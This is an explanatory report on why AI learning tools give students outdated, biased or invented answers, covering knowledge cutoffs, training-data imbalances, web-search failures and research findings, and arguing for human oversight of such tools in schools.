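# Student over-trust in outdated or biased AI answers, and the case for human oversight of AI learning tools

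## What does it mean to trust an AI learning tool too much?

Over-trust in an AI learning tool means believing the tool is more reliable than it is. An AI learning tool is any AI system that a student learns from or that a teacher uses to prepare lessons and feedback, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT and tutoring programs for a single subject. These tools answer many school questions correctly, but they also give wrong answers, some outdated and some biased, that read as smoothly as the right ones.

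Suppose a twelve-year-old making a poster about the solar system asks a chatbot how many moons Saturn has. In December 2026 the right answer is 293. The count was 146 until March 2025, when the International Astronomical Union recognised 128 more, for a total of 274, according to the University of British Columbia announcement *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* (2025). Eleven more in March 2026 brought the total to 285, the count given in *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn*. Seven more in April and one in June made 293. A chatbot that answers "274" is giving a number that was correct for a year. The student has no obvious reason to doubt it, since the figure is precise and the question doesn't sound like one whose answer changes.

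### Where the answer comes from

Nearly all of these tools rely on a large language model, a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, describes this training data as including textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites. Developers split the data into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, if x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a text, training aims to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). To answer a question, the model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers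 train the model further to make it a helpful assistant, but most of its knowledge comes from learning to predict text.

That sum doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or when it was written. The training data contain many sentences about the number of Saturn's moons, with 82 in pages from 2019, 146 in later pages and 274 in even later ones. All of them affect the prediction. A capable model can learn from context which figure is newer, but this part of training scores it only on how well it matches the text.

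A model's training data also end at some point. The knowledge cutoff is the date, as reported by its developer, after which the data contain little or nothing. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for each one, the date up to which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026. Astronomers announced 18 moons of Saturn between those dates and one more on 17 June, so the model's knowledge of Saturn's moons was already out of date when it was released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, which is late enough to include 292 moons but not the most recent one. Some newer models have a shorter gap between cutoff and release, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a June cutoff and a September release, but there is always a gap.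 The reported date can also make a model seem more current than it is, because its knowledge of a given subject often stops earlier, at its effective cutoff.

A model's training data can omit even events in the model's own history. Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. In August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced instructions for Claude that include a notice about these events, because the training data ended too early to cover them.

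Retrieval is the usual remedy for outdated answers. The tool turns the question into a search, fetches documents from the web or from a fixed collection such as a course's readings, and adds their text to the question. The model then predicts an answer using that text, while its parameters stay the same. The answer is therefore only as current as the page the search finds. For the number of moons Saturn has, NASA's *Saturn Moons* gives 274, while NASA's *Saturn Moons Facts* gives 146. The German Aerospace Center's *Saturn's moons and rings*, updated in October 2026, gives the current figure of 293, but the sentence before it ranks Saturn behind Jupiter, which had 101 moons in March. The model may also not search at all. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a paper on estimating models' real cutoffs, points out that a model with a search engine may fail to recognise that a question is time-sensitive. "How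 many moons does Saturn have?" contains no word like "latest" to show that the answer may have changed.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

The answer in the Saturn case was once correct but is now outdated. This is probably the most forgivable kind of mistake, and many classroom books contain the same one.

Biased output is harder to identify. It systematically favours or omits certain groups or views, or treats people differently for reasons unrelated to the task. Robert Maloy and Torrey Trust of the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for lesson plans on each of 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade history and social science curriculum, using both a plain prompt and one that asked for a "highly interactive" lesson. *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans* (Klein, 2025) reports that only about a quarter of the 310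 plans had any multicultural content, with little difference between the three chatbots (23% to 27%). Trust thought even this share might be too high, since almost all of those plans were for standards that were already about diverse groups. Klein gives no comparison with plans that teachers wrote, so the result shows an omission but not that teachers would have done better. Every sentence in such a plan can be true, and a single lesson on Shays' Rebellion, an uprising of Massachusetts farmers in the 1780s, can look fine. The slant appears only when someone checks how many of a few hundred lessons include multicultural content.

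Bias can also affect feedback. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which prompts with male-associated names received more confident or positive assessments than the same prompts with female-associated names. A student who sees only the comments on her own essay can't tell whether they would have been different if she had a male name.

A fabricated answer, often called a hallucination, was never true and has no source. In the standard school example, a student asks for five sources on the Articles of Confederation and gets a reference to a journal article that does not exist, with a plausible title and author and a volume number. The training data contain countless references, so the model can reproduce their form well even when it has learned little about the subject. This is most likely to happen on topics that Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes as "rare,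 recent, or niche".

An AI tool can also start from correct facts and still give a wrong answer. For example, it might tell a student that a price cut by 20% and later raised by 20% is back where it started, when it is 4% lower (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96). *Evaluating AI-generated content*, a University of Queensland guide for students, reports that ChatGPT gave the tuning of a guitar, from the lowest string to the highest, as E-B-G-D-A-E, which is the right six notes in reverse order.

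Only the outdated and biased answers come directly from old or slanted data. Newer and better-balanced text would reduce both. It would help less with the invented article, which comes from predicting something plausible where the model has little information, and would do almost nothing about the shop's prices. Students are often told to beware of AI because its information is old. This advice is correct, but a student who checks only for old information will check the answer about moons and accept the percentages without checking them.

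### Trust, reliance and lost effort

Over-trust is an attitude, which makes it hard to measure. Experimenters can instead count cases of over-reliance, the behaviour of acting on a tool's wrong answer. They give students a tool that is sometimes wrong and record whether the students follow each answer. This gives four possible outcomes, since each answer is either right or wrong and the student either follows it or doesn't.

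| | Student accepts the answer | Student rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Tool is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Students' behaviour usually matches their attitude towards an AI tool, but not always. A student with ten minutes left before a deadline may copy an answer she distrusts. Another may believe everything the tool produces and come to no harm that day because it was all correct.

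The table also shows why "trust it less" is poor advice by itself, because general suspicion is no substitute for telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A student who accepts everything makes 100 mistakes, all from over-reliance. A student who hears that AI is unreliable and rejects one answer in five at random still accepts 80 wrong answers and also rejects 180 right ones, which makes 260 mistakes. A student with some skill, who catches half of the wrong answers and rejects only 5% of the right ones, makes 50 + 45 = 95 mistakes, barely fewer than the student who never checked. These totals count both kinds of mistake equally, but accepting a wrong answer may leave a student with a false belief for years, while rejecting a right one may mean a few minutes with a textbook.

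Biased output does not fit the table well. A teacher who uses a lesson plan that leaves people out has not accepted a false statement like "274 moons," so experiments that count accepted errors will mostly miss this kind of harm.

They will also miss a harm that has nothing to do with errors. A student who hands in a flawless AI solution has relied on a tool that was right, which puts her in the top left cell of the table, but she may have learned nothing. Delikoura and colleagues explain this through cognitive load theory, which separates the effort that a clumsy presentation demands from the effort that builds lasting knowledge. A chatbot can spare the student the first kind, but may spare her the second too. Like many writers, Delikoura and colleagues also call this dependence "over-reliance", and the double meaning causes a good deal of confusion. A tool that never erred would end over-reliance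 in the table's sense, but it would probably lead students to skip even more of the effort that builds knowledge.

Students worry mostly about putting in less effort themselves. In surveys by the research institute RAND, the share of US middle school students who were concerned that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December (Prothero, 2026). This increase is not evidence that students doubt the answers they get, since students could worry about their own thinking because the tool seems so dependable.

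### How many people this concerns

Most students and most teachers in the United States use AI. *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that 62% of students in RAND's nationally representative panel, which runs from middle school to college, used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May. MeriTalk puts the same survey's sample at 1,214 and attributes the increase to middle and high schools. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti and Schwartz, 2026), which draws on a newer RAND survey of about 1,800 teenagers, shows use still rising fast into 2026. Higher-income parents also encourage their teenagers to use AI more than lower-income parents do.

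Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* gives a higher figure, with up to 84% of US high school students using AI for schoolwork by mid-2025. That figure leaves out younger pupils and covers any schoolwork, which probably explains much of the difference. What students use the tools for matters more here than the exact total. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly half of US teenagers said they had used chatbots for research, and more than 40% for help with maths problems. These uses expose students to outdated facts and invented sources in research, and to bad reasoning in maths.

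In a Gallup poll published in October, 59% of US K–12 educators said they had used AI tools the year before (Brenan, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, put the figure at 85% for the 2024–25 school year (GovTech, *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up*, 2026). Teachers probably haven't given up AI in such numbers since then, so the gap more likely comes from differences in the questions and samples.

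### The case for oversight

Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person with the knowledge and authority to intervene can check, correct, limit or stop an AI tool. It can mean anything from a teacher reading each answer to a district deciding which products to buy. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

1. AI learning tools give wrong answers often enough to matter.
2. Students fail to notice many of them.
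3. The errors that slip through harm learning.
4. A supervising human would catch them.

The argument needs all four, and each is open to test.

The first claim may become less true as AI tools improve. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert assessment. But even a model that never hallucinates has a cutoff date, and its lesson plans can still leave people out. Better tools may also make the second claim truer, since a student who has had a hundred good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

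The second claim is somewhat plausible even without experimental evidence, because learners don't yet know the subject. A guitar player would spot the reversed strings at once, but a beginner might tune the instrument by them. The University of Queensland guide nevertheless makes the student the "human in the loop", the person who evaluates what the tool produces. The guitar example can't establish how often students miss errors, but researchers have measured this.

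People should not take the third claim for granted, though they tend to. A wrong moon count on a poster does little harm, but a wrong rule about percentages can do more if a student carries it into an exam and then into adult life. Stanford SCALE notes that the evidence does not yet show whether AI helps students learn, which makes it hard to estimate how much its errors reduce learning.

The proposal depends entirely on the fourth claim, which holds better for some errors than for others. A teacher who searches for the invented article will find that it doesn't exist, and a maths teacher will notice what is wrong with the shop's prices. Teachers are less certain to catch an error about the moons, because one who last looked up the number in 2020 will remember 82 and might well mark a correct 293 as wrong. Anyone who reads lesson plans one at a time won't notice which groups are missing.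 Supervisors are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Only about half of the teachers in the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey had received any training or information about AI from their school. Much of the AI use in these surveys is for homework, which students mostly do where no teacher can see the screen.

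## Why do AI models give out-of-date answers?

A language model gives out-of-date answers partly because its training data stop at a cutoff date, and partly because old facts take up more of those data than new ones. The cutoff is the better-known cause, but it doesn't explain why models also give outdated answers about facts that changed a year or more before it.

### How an old fact outnumbers a new one

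Suppose a country's voting age is 18, and people publish 100 web pages a year that say so. After nine years, parliament lowers the age to 16, and over the next year another 100 pages give the new age. The 900 old pages stay online. A developer then trains a model on all 1,000 pages, so its training cutoff is a full year after the change.

If p is the probability the model gives to "18" and 1 − p the probability it gives to "16", the voting age's share of the sum that training minimizes is

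L(p) = −900 log p − 100 log(1 − p).

If 900 training pages give the old figure, "18", and 100 give the new one, the training loss is smallest where 900/p = 100/(1 − p), with p the probability the model assigns to "18". This gives p = 0.9. A chatbot that always picks the most probable token will answer "18" every time, and one that picks tokens in proportion to their probability will answer "18" nine times in ten. If 100 more pages with the new figure appear each year, and none with the old one, the two figures will be equally common after eight more years.

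Real training isn't this crude, because the model also learns from context. If the newer pages say "since the reform" or mention the year, a question that mentions the year can bring out the new figure. But *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) points out that models learn from web text written at many different times, generally with no date attached. A student's question usually has no date in it either. A famous change can produce more pages in a week than the old fact did in ten years, so the model is most likely to give the old fact when the change drew little attention.

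The way developers collect text makes the imbalance worse. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web, including old pages that are still online. Suppose 100 pages giving the voting age are published each year, the age changes at the start of the fifth year, and the archive makes one crawl at the end of each year. The five crawls contain 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 pages, or 1,500 copies in total. Only 100 copies, or about 7%, give the new age, although 20% of the distinct pages do. Developers try to remove duplicates, which would restore the share to 20% if their software recognised all the copies.

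### What researchers found in older models

Evidence that this happens in practice comes from models whose training data are public. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to estimate it. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on each month's versions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token, so a low value means the model predicts the text well. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest perplexity.

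For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile's makers had deliberately included three times. The RedPajamas model's training data contained a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted article versions from mid-2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched the data, they found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, many of them from web crawls. The makers of another model, FalconRW, had left out Wikipedia's own site, but its articles got in through copies on other sites.

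The removal of duplicates missed some basic cases, such as a pair of documents that differed only in their spacing. In the Pile, removing duplicates made the effective cutoff earlier, because it took out the deliberate extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia and left older versions from web crawls. Larger models did no better than smaller ones trained on the same data.

Perplexity measures familiarity with wording, and most sentences in a Wikipedia article stay true from one year to the next, so a 2019 effective cutoff doesn't mean that every answer dates from 2019. To test the answers directly, Zhao and colleagues built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They then compared models' answers with the correct ones for every year. Llama 2, a Meta model with a September 2022 cutoff, matched the correct answers for 2019 better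 than those for any other year.

The model often contained the newer answers anyway. Zhao and colleagues scored the largest Llama 2 from 0 to 100 on how much its wording overlapped with the correct answers. It scored 17 against the answers for 2022, and 56 when they compared each answer with the year it fitted best. Many of its answers had therefore been true, or partly true, at some point. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples raised the 2022 score to 27. A short round of extra training raised it to 28, even though the training used different questions, chosen because the model could already sometimes answer them. This roughly fits the voting-age example, where "16" still has a probability of 0.1 and a hint in the question can make it more likely. Students can also try putting the date in the question, but it may not help much, as a score of 27 is still low.

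The clearest comparison of reported and actual cutoffs is *LLMLagBench*, which tested many models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. It scored the answers from 0 to 2 and looked for dates when scores dropped. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024, in line with its reported cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a reported cutoff of July 2024, but its scores fell in September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4, with a reported cutoff of January 2025, declined in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024.

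*LLMLagBench* suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 went through one large round of training on text up to early 2023 and a smaller one later. That may be right, but the scores of twelve of the models, from nine companies, first drop in that same month, and the companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting text at once. The models may share a source of web text that shrank then, or the questions may get harder at that point.

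Asking a model for its cutoff does not help. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its scores fell and almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI reports.

### Why the model gives no warning

Many models now decline to answer questions about news that is missing from their training text. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the *LLMLagBench* questions on events after December 2024. Smaller models decline less often. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 declined 46% of questions about events after its training cutoff, and the 4-billion-parameter version declined 13%.

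When a fact has changed, the training data do contain an answer, often a well-documented one. In the voting-age example, the outdated answer has a probability of 0.9, and this would be close to 1 if Parliament had changed the law after the cutoff. Judged by these probabilities alone, the outdated answer looks excellent. *LLMLagBench* describes a case in which Llama 3.1 relied on older and looser American limits to answer a question about factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood. It didn't mention that this level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, or that its information might be old.

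Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured how poorly a model's confidence warns of outdated answers. They took 1,342 facts with dated histories from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, covering heads of government, sports coaches, heads of organisations and company owners. They turned these facts into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year, and put them to six models. They sorted the answers into five categories, shown here with the paper's examples from a small version of Llama 2.

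| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right person or company | Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | One already replaced before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | One already replaced before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (it is Luis Enrique) |
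| Obsolete-current | Yes | The one in place at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it is Jelavić) |

The training cutoff is enough to explain the answer about Pennsylvania, but not Toshiba or Tuchel, because both had been replaced before it. The amount of older text in the training data is a more likely cause there. Most answers in the last row are fabricated, although a genuine name could also appear there if it is missing from Wikidata's records.

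Elbadry and colleagues then compared ways of detecting which facts had changed since the cutoff. They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Methods based on confidence or consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56, none much better than a coin flip. Some measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Another, semantic entropy, generates several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree in meaning. Nearly a third of the stale-recall answers had less uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

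A probe of the model's internal states did far better, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. While a model produces an answer, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Elbadry and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the facts, labeled as changed or unchanged, and tested the probe on the other 20%.

This result is surprising because no model can contain news of an event that happened after its training data ended. The probe presumably picks up signs that a change was likely. One such sign is that some jobs change hands often, and a simple formula based on past turnover scored 0.71 on the facts where it could be applied. But the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so turnover doesn't fully explain the result. Elbadry and colleagues also gave identical questions to pairs of models when the fact had changed between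 the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97% of the time, so the signal depends on the model and not just on the question, though its source remains unclear.

A developer could use such a probe to decide which answers to look up, though search can also fail. In a simulation that allowed one lookup for every five questions, the probe found 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 45% for a standard confidence measure. Students can't use the probe themselves because they see only the model's text. The six models tested were also old and small, with at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Larger models may well express more doubt about old facts, but Elbadry and colleagues left that test for future work.

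### Are models stuck in the past?

The evidence so far suggests that models favour older knowledge, but two studies in medicine complicate this. Official medical advice changes often, and the changes are dated.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions for which the Cochrane Collaboration had changed its conclusion. Cochrane gathers all the good evidence on a question and updates its conclusions as more comes in. In 2011, for example, there was too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 the evidence suggested that they might, a little. The models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. They gave the outdated label in 32% to 41% of cases, which Vladika and colleagues present as a consistent reliance on outdated knowledge.

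The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model guessing at random among the three labels would pick the outdated one 33% of the time. Two of the eight models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, also matched the latest labels better than the outdated ones. Vladika and colleagues have better evidence. They read many of the models' explanations and often found references to old reviews, many published about a decade earlier. Across a larger set of 16,501 questions, models did worse on those from recent years. And in OLMo 2's public training data, the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones, as expected from the page-count argument.

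Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found nearly the opposite. They used successive versions of official treatment guidelines to write 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current advice, the superseded advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time. Even the small models preferred the current advice. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question so that the older guideline became the right answer, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been, so these models seem to have trouble answering for an earlier date.

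The studies conflict less than they appear to. Guan and colleagues named the year in their questions, and Zhao and colleagues had already found that doing so leads models to use newer knowledge. A new guideline from a national medical society also probably gets far more attention online than a revised Cochrane review. And because guidelines usually change for good reasons, a model with sound general medical knowledge might pick the newer advice without having learned the guideline. The studies agree on one point, since Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines and that it declined gradually over the years, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

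A model holds knowledge from many years at once and is bad at telling which year each piece belongs to, so it is at least too simple to say that models are stuck in the past. Guan and colleagues tested this by asking whether an old and a new recommendation were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right year in fewer than 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no sensible pattern. Students may therefore get advice from 2015 when they ask what doctors recommend now, or today's advice when they are writing a history essay about 2015.

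### Cutoffs in late 2026, and the subjects where they matter

Developers have considerably shortened the gap between a model's cutoff and its release. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all of its current models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September, four to five months after its cutoff. Google's *Gemini models* lists a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, an older model that Google last updated ten months later, in November 2025.

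Many students don't use the newest models, though. In August 2026, OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for free ChatGPT users (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Its training data must end before then. Newer models tend to reach paying customers first. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to subscribers and to institutions with business or education plans (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). A student whose school has bought such a plan may get more up-to-date answers than one with a free account.

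*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) calls cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee" and notes that developers define them differently. Some developers give a date that covers only the main round of training, though later rounds add some newer information. Anthropic's "reliable" cutoff can also come well before the end of the training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, the reliable cutoff was February 2025 and the training data ended in July, according to a table on a personal website, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). Developers keep their training data private, so it's hard to tell how far today's effective cutoffs lag behind the reported ones. Anthropic says it removed duplicates from the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the makers of RedPajamas did the same, so this may not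 rule out a lag.

Whether this matters to a student depends on how fast the subject changes. The turnover formula that Elbadry and colleagues compared with their probe gives a rough estimate. If a fact changes on average ρ times a year, the chance that it has changed within t years is 1 − exp(−ρt). The next table applies this formula to a student in December 2026, first with a model whose knowledge actually runs to June, then with one whose knowledge of the subject stops two years earlier.

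| How often the fact changes | Chance it is outdated after 6 months | Chance it is outdated after 2½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years (a football coach) | 22% | 71% |
| Every 5 years (a head of government) | 10% | 39% |
| Every 50 years (a constitutional rule) | 1% | 5% |

The turnover rates are only illustrative, but the columns differ greatly, and a student who knows the reported cutoff still doesn't know which column applies.

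AI answers are most likely to be out of date in civics and current affairs, because office-holders and laws change. Health education comes close behind, along with economics and business, where tax rates and company owners change. In geography and astronomy, numbers such as populations and moon counts are much more likely to be out of date than explanations. School mathematics, grammar and the set texts in literature hardly change, so a model with a 2020 cutoff would serve about as well for them as a new one.

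Computing changes as fast as any of these subjects, because programmers keep revising the software libraries that students learn to use. But outdated code often fails to run, so the student discovers the problem within a minute. A student who names last year's health minister in a civics essay gets no such warning.

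## Does web search keep the answers current?

Most popular chatbots can now search the web, so they don't need current facts in their training data. This is the best reason to think knowledge cutoffs no longer matter much, and the evidence for it is strong. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the default model for free ChatGPT users, on 225 facts that had changed after its cutoff, such as which club a footballer plays for. Only 23% of the answers it gave to open questions were right without search, compared with 93.5% with search.

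Chatbots with search can also answer questions about very recent events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. Four scored above 90%, though the best ones scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Turning search off lowered scores by 31 to 46 points.

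A student who asks a current chatbot a plain question about a recent change will usually get the right answer. But searching takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can lead to an outdated answer.

### One question, step by step

In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, a question a business student might ask when checking an essay. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's website.

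The model must first decide whether to search. Luna always did in this study, but chatbots differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Searching more often didn't always help. Another model scored the answers for factual accuracy on a five-point scale. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.8 to 3.5, while Claude's fell from 3.4 to 3.3.

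The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five older or smaller models about facts from two days of news in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for more than 90% of the questions, while Mistral Small searched for only 20%. The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1, rewarding it for searching and answering correctly and penalizing most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 when the question contained a year or a word like "latest", and below 0.6 when it didn't. This is another reason for students to put the date in their questions.

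The model then has to word the query. Luna's was "site:paypal.com Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership", which limited the search to one website and included the name of the man who had left, so it was likely to bring up old pages about him. Models often leave out the date as well. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports that standard legal search agents rarely put a time limit in their queries. Its example is a question about probation under Article 74 of China's criminal law, for which the right answer in 2009 was the opposite of the right answer in 2023.

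Each chatbot then uses its own search engine to pick and rank pages. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither site appeared in Claude's. All six chatbots in the BBC test did worst on Hindi news, with an average of 79% against 89% to 91% for the other regions, and for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A search engine can also favour new pages too much. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that models with web search did much better on questions about recent law than older law, probably because the search returned current versions of the statutes.

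The model must then choose between conflicting pages. It can answer from snippets alone, the short extracts shown in search results, and Luna did so in 54% of cases. This is risky because snippets often conflict. For the sports questions, the new club appeared in at least one snippet for 72% of the players, and the old club for 70%. Walters and colleagues also gave seven model set-ups identical lists of ten results. Answers from snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) attributes 20% of more than 7,000 failed searches to relying on snippets and another 10% to preferring blogs to official sites.

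Models may open pages more often for easier questions, so these figures don't prove that opening a page prevents errors, but a more direct test suggests that it does. Walters and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 4 a list of search results for 50 outdated claims about athletes. The model opened no pages and accepted 14 of them as true. It accepted none when the researchers put the right page in the prompt.

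Even then, the final answer can be wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims when given the right page. Walters and colleagues examined the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, on prompts that contained both the old club and the new one. In the failed cases, the new club ranked higher in some earlier layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few.

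A link doesn't guarantee that the answer matches the source. When models cited a page for an outdated answer, the page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, so reading it would have exposed the mistake to students. Reading the page wouldn't have helped in the PayPal case, because the cited article was itself out of date.

### Harder questions and conflicting pages

Many of the facts in these tests appear in a single sentence on a single page. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied harder questions about fast-changing subjects. They took 144 from three existing sets:

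- 49 from FreshQA, which need several steps of reasoning
- 31 from InfoDeepSeek, whose makers designed them for systems that search repeatedly
- 64 from SealQA, whose makers rewrote each question until leading models consistently failed it

Thirteen models answered the questions with and without search, using a high reasoning setting.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
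| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.2% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.9% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 29.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |
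| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

Search helped every model, but the best one still got three in ten questions wrong. With search, GPT-5.4 got 86% of questions right on FreshQA and 55% on SealQA. Many of the test questions were included because models kept failing them, so these results don't show how often models would be wrong in a classroom.

Hu and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand and found that the answer key was sometimes wrong, usually because the correct answer had changed since the key was written. GPT-5.4's true score was therefore probably above 70%. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) estimated that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers in five popular test sets were out of date by July 2025. One key still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong.

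To find out where the models failed, Hu and colleagues checked whether each search had found the necessary information. They then gave the model only the right pages. If it answered correctly, they put the other pages back, and a wrong answer then meant that those pages had caused the error. For GPT-5.4, 89% of the failures they examined involved a mistake after retrieval, and 28% involved a bad query or a missing page, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. Most of the mistakes after retrieval came from conflicting pages. The GPT-5.4 percentages correspond to 16 and 5 of only 18 failures, so they are rough.

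Suzgun and colleagues found nearly the opposite for news, where more than 70% of errors came from retrieving the wrong page or nothing useful. The questions probably explain the difference. Each BBC question depends on a detail in one article, so a chatbot that finds the article has the answer. Searches for the questions in the later study return many pages that partly contradict each other.

Picking the newest page doesn't reliably settle such disagreements. Old pages list two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, as tied at four Album of the Year wins, which stopped being true in February 2024. A page from 2026 describes Taylor Swift as having the most wins "among artists", which leaves out engineers. In a controlled test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini scored 71% with only the right pages and 65% with outdated pages added. It scored 56% with a mixture of outdated pages and pages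 about slightly different questions, and 43% when invented pages and old pages with new dates were also added.

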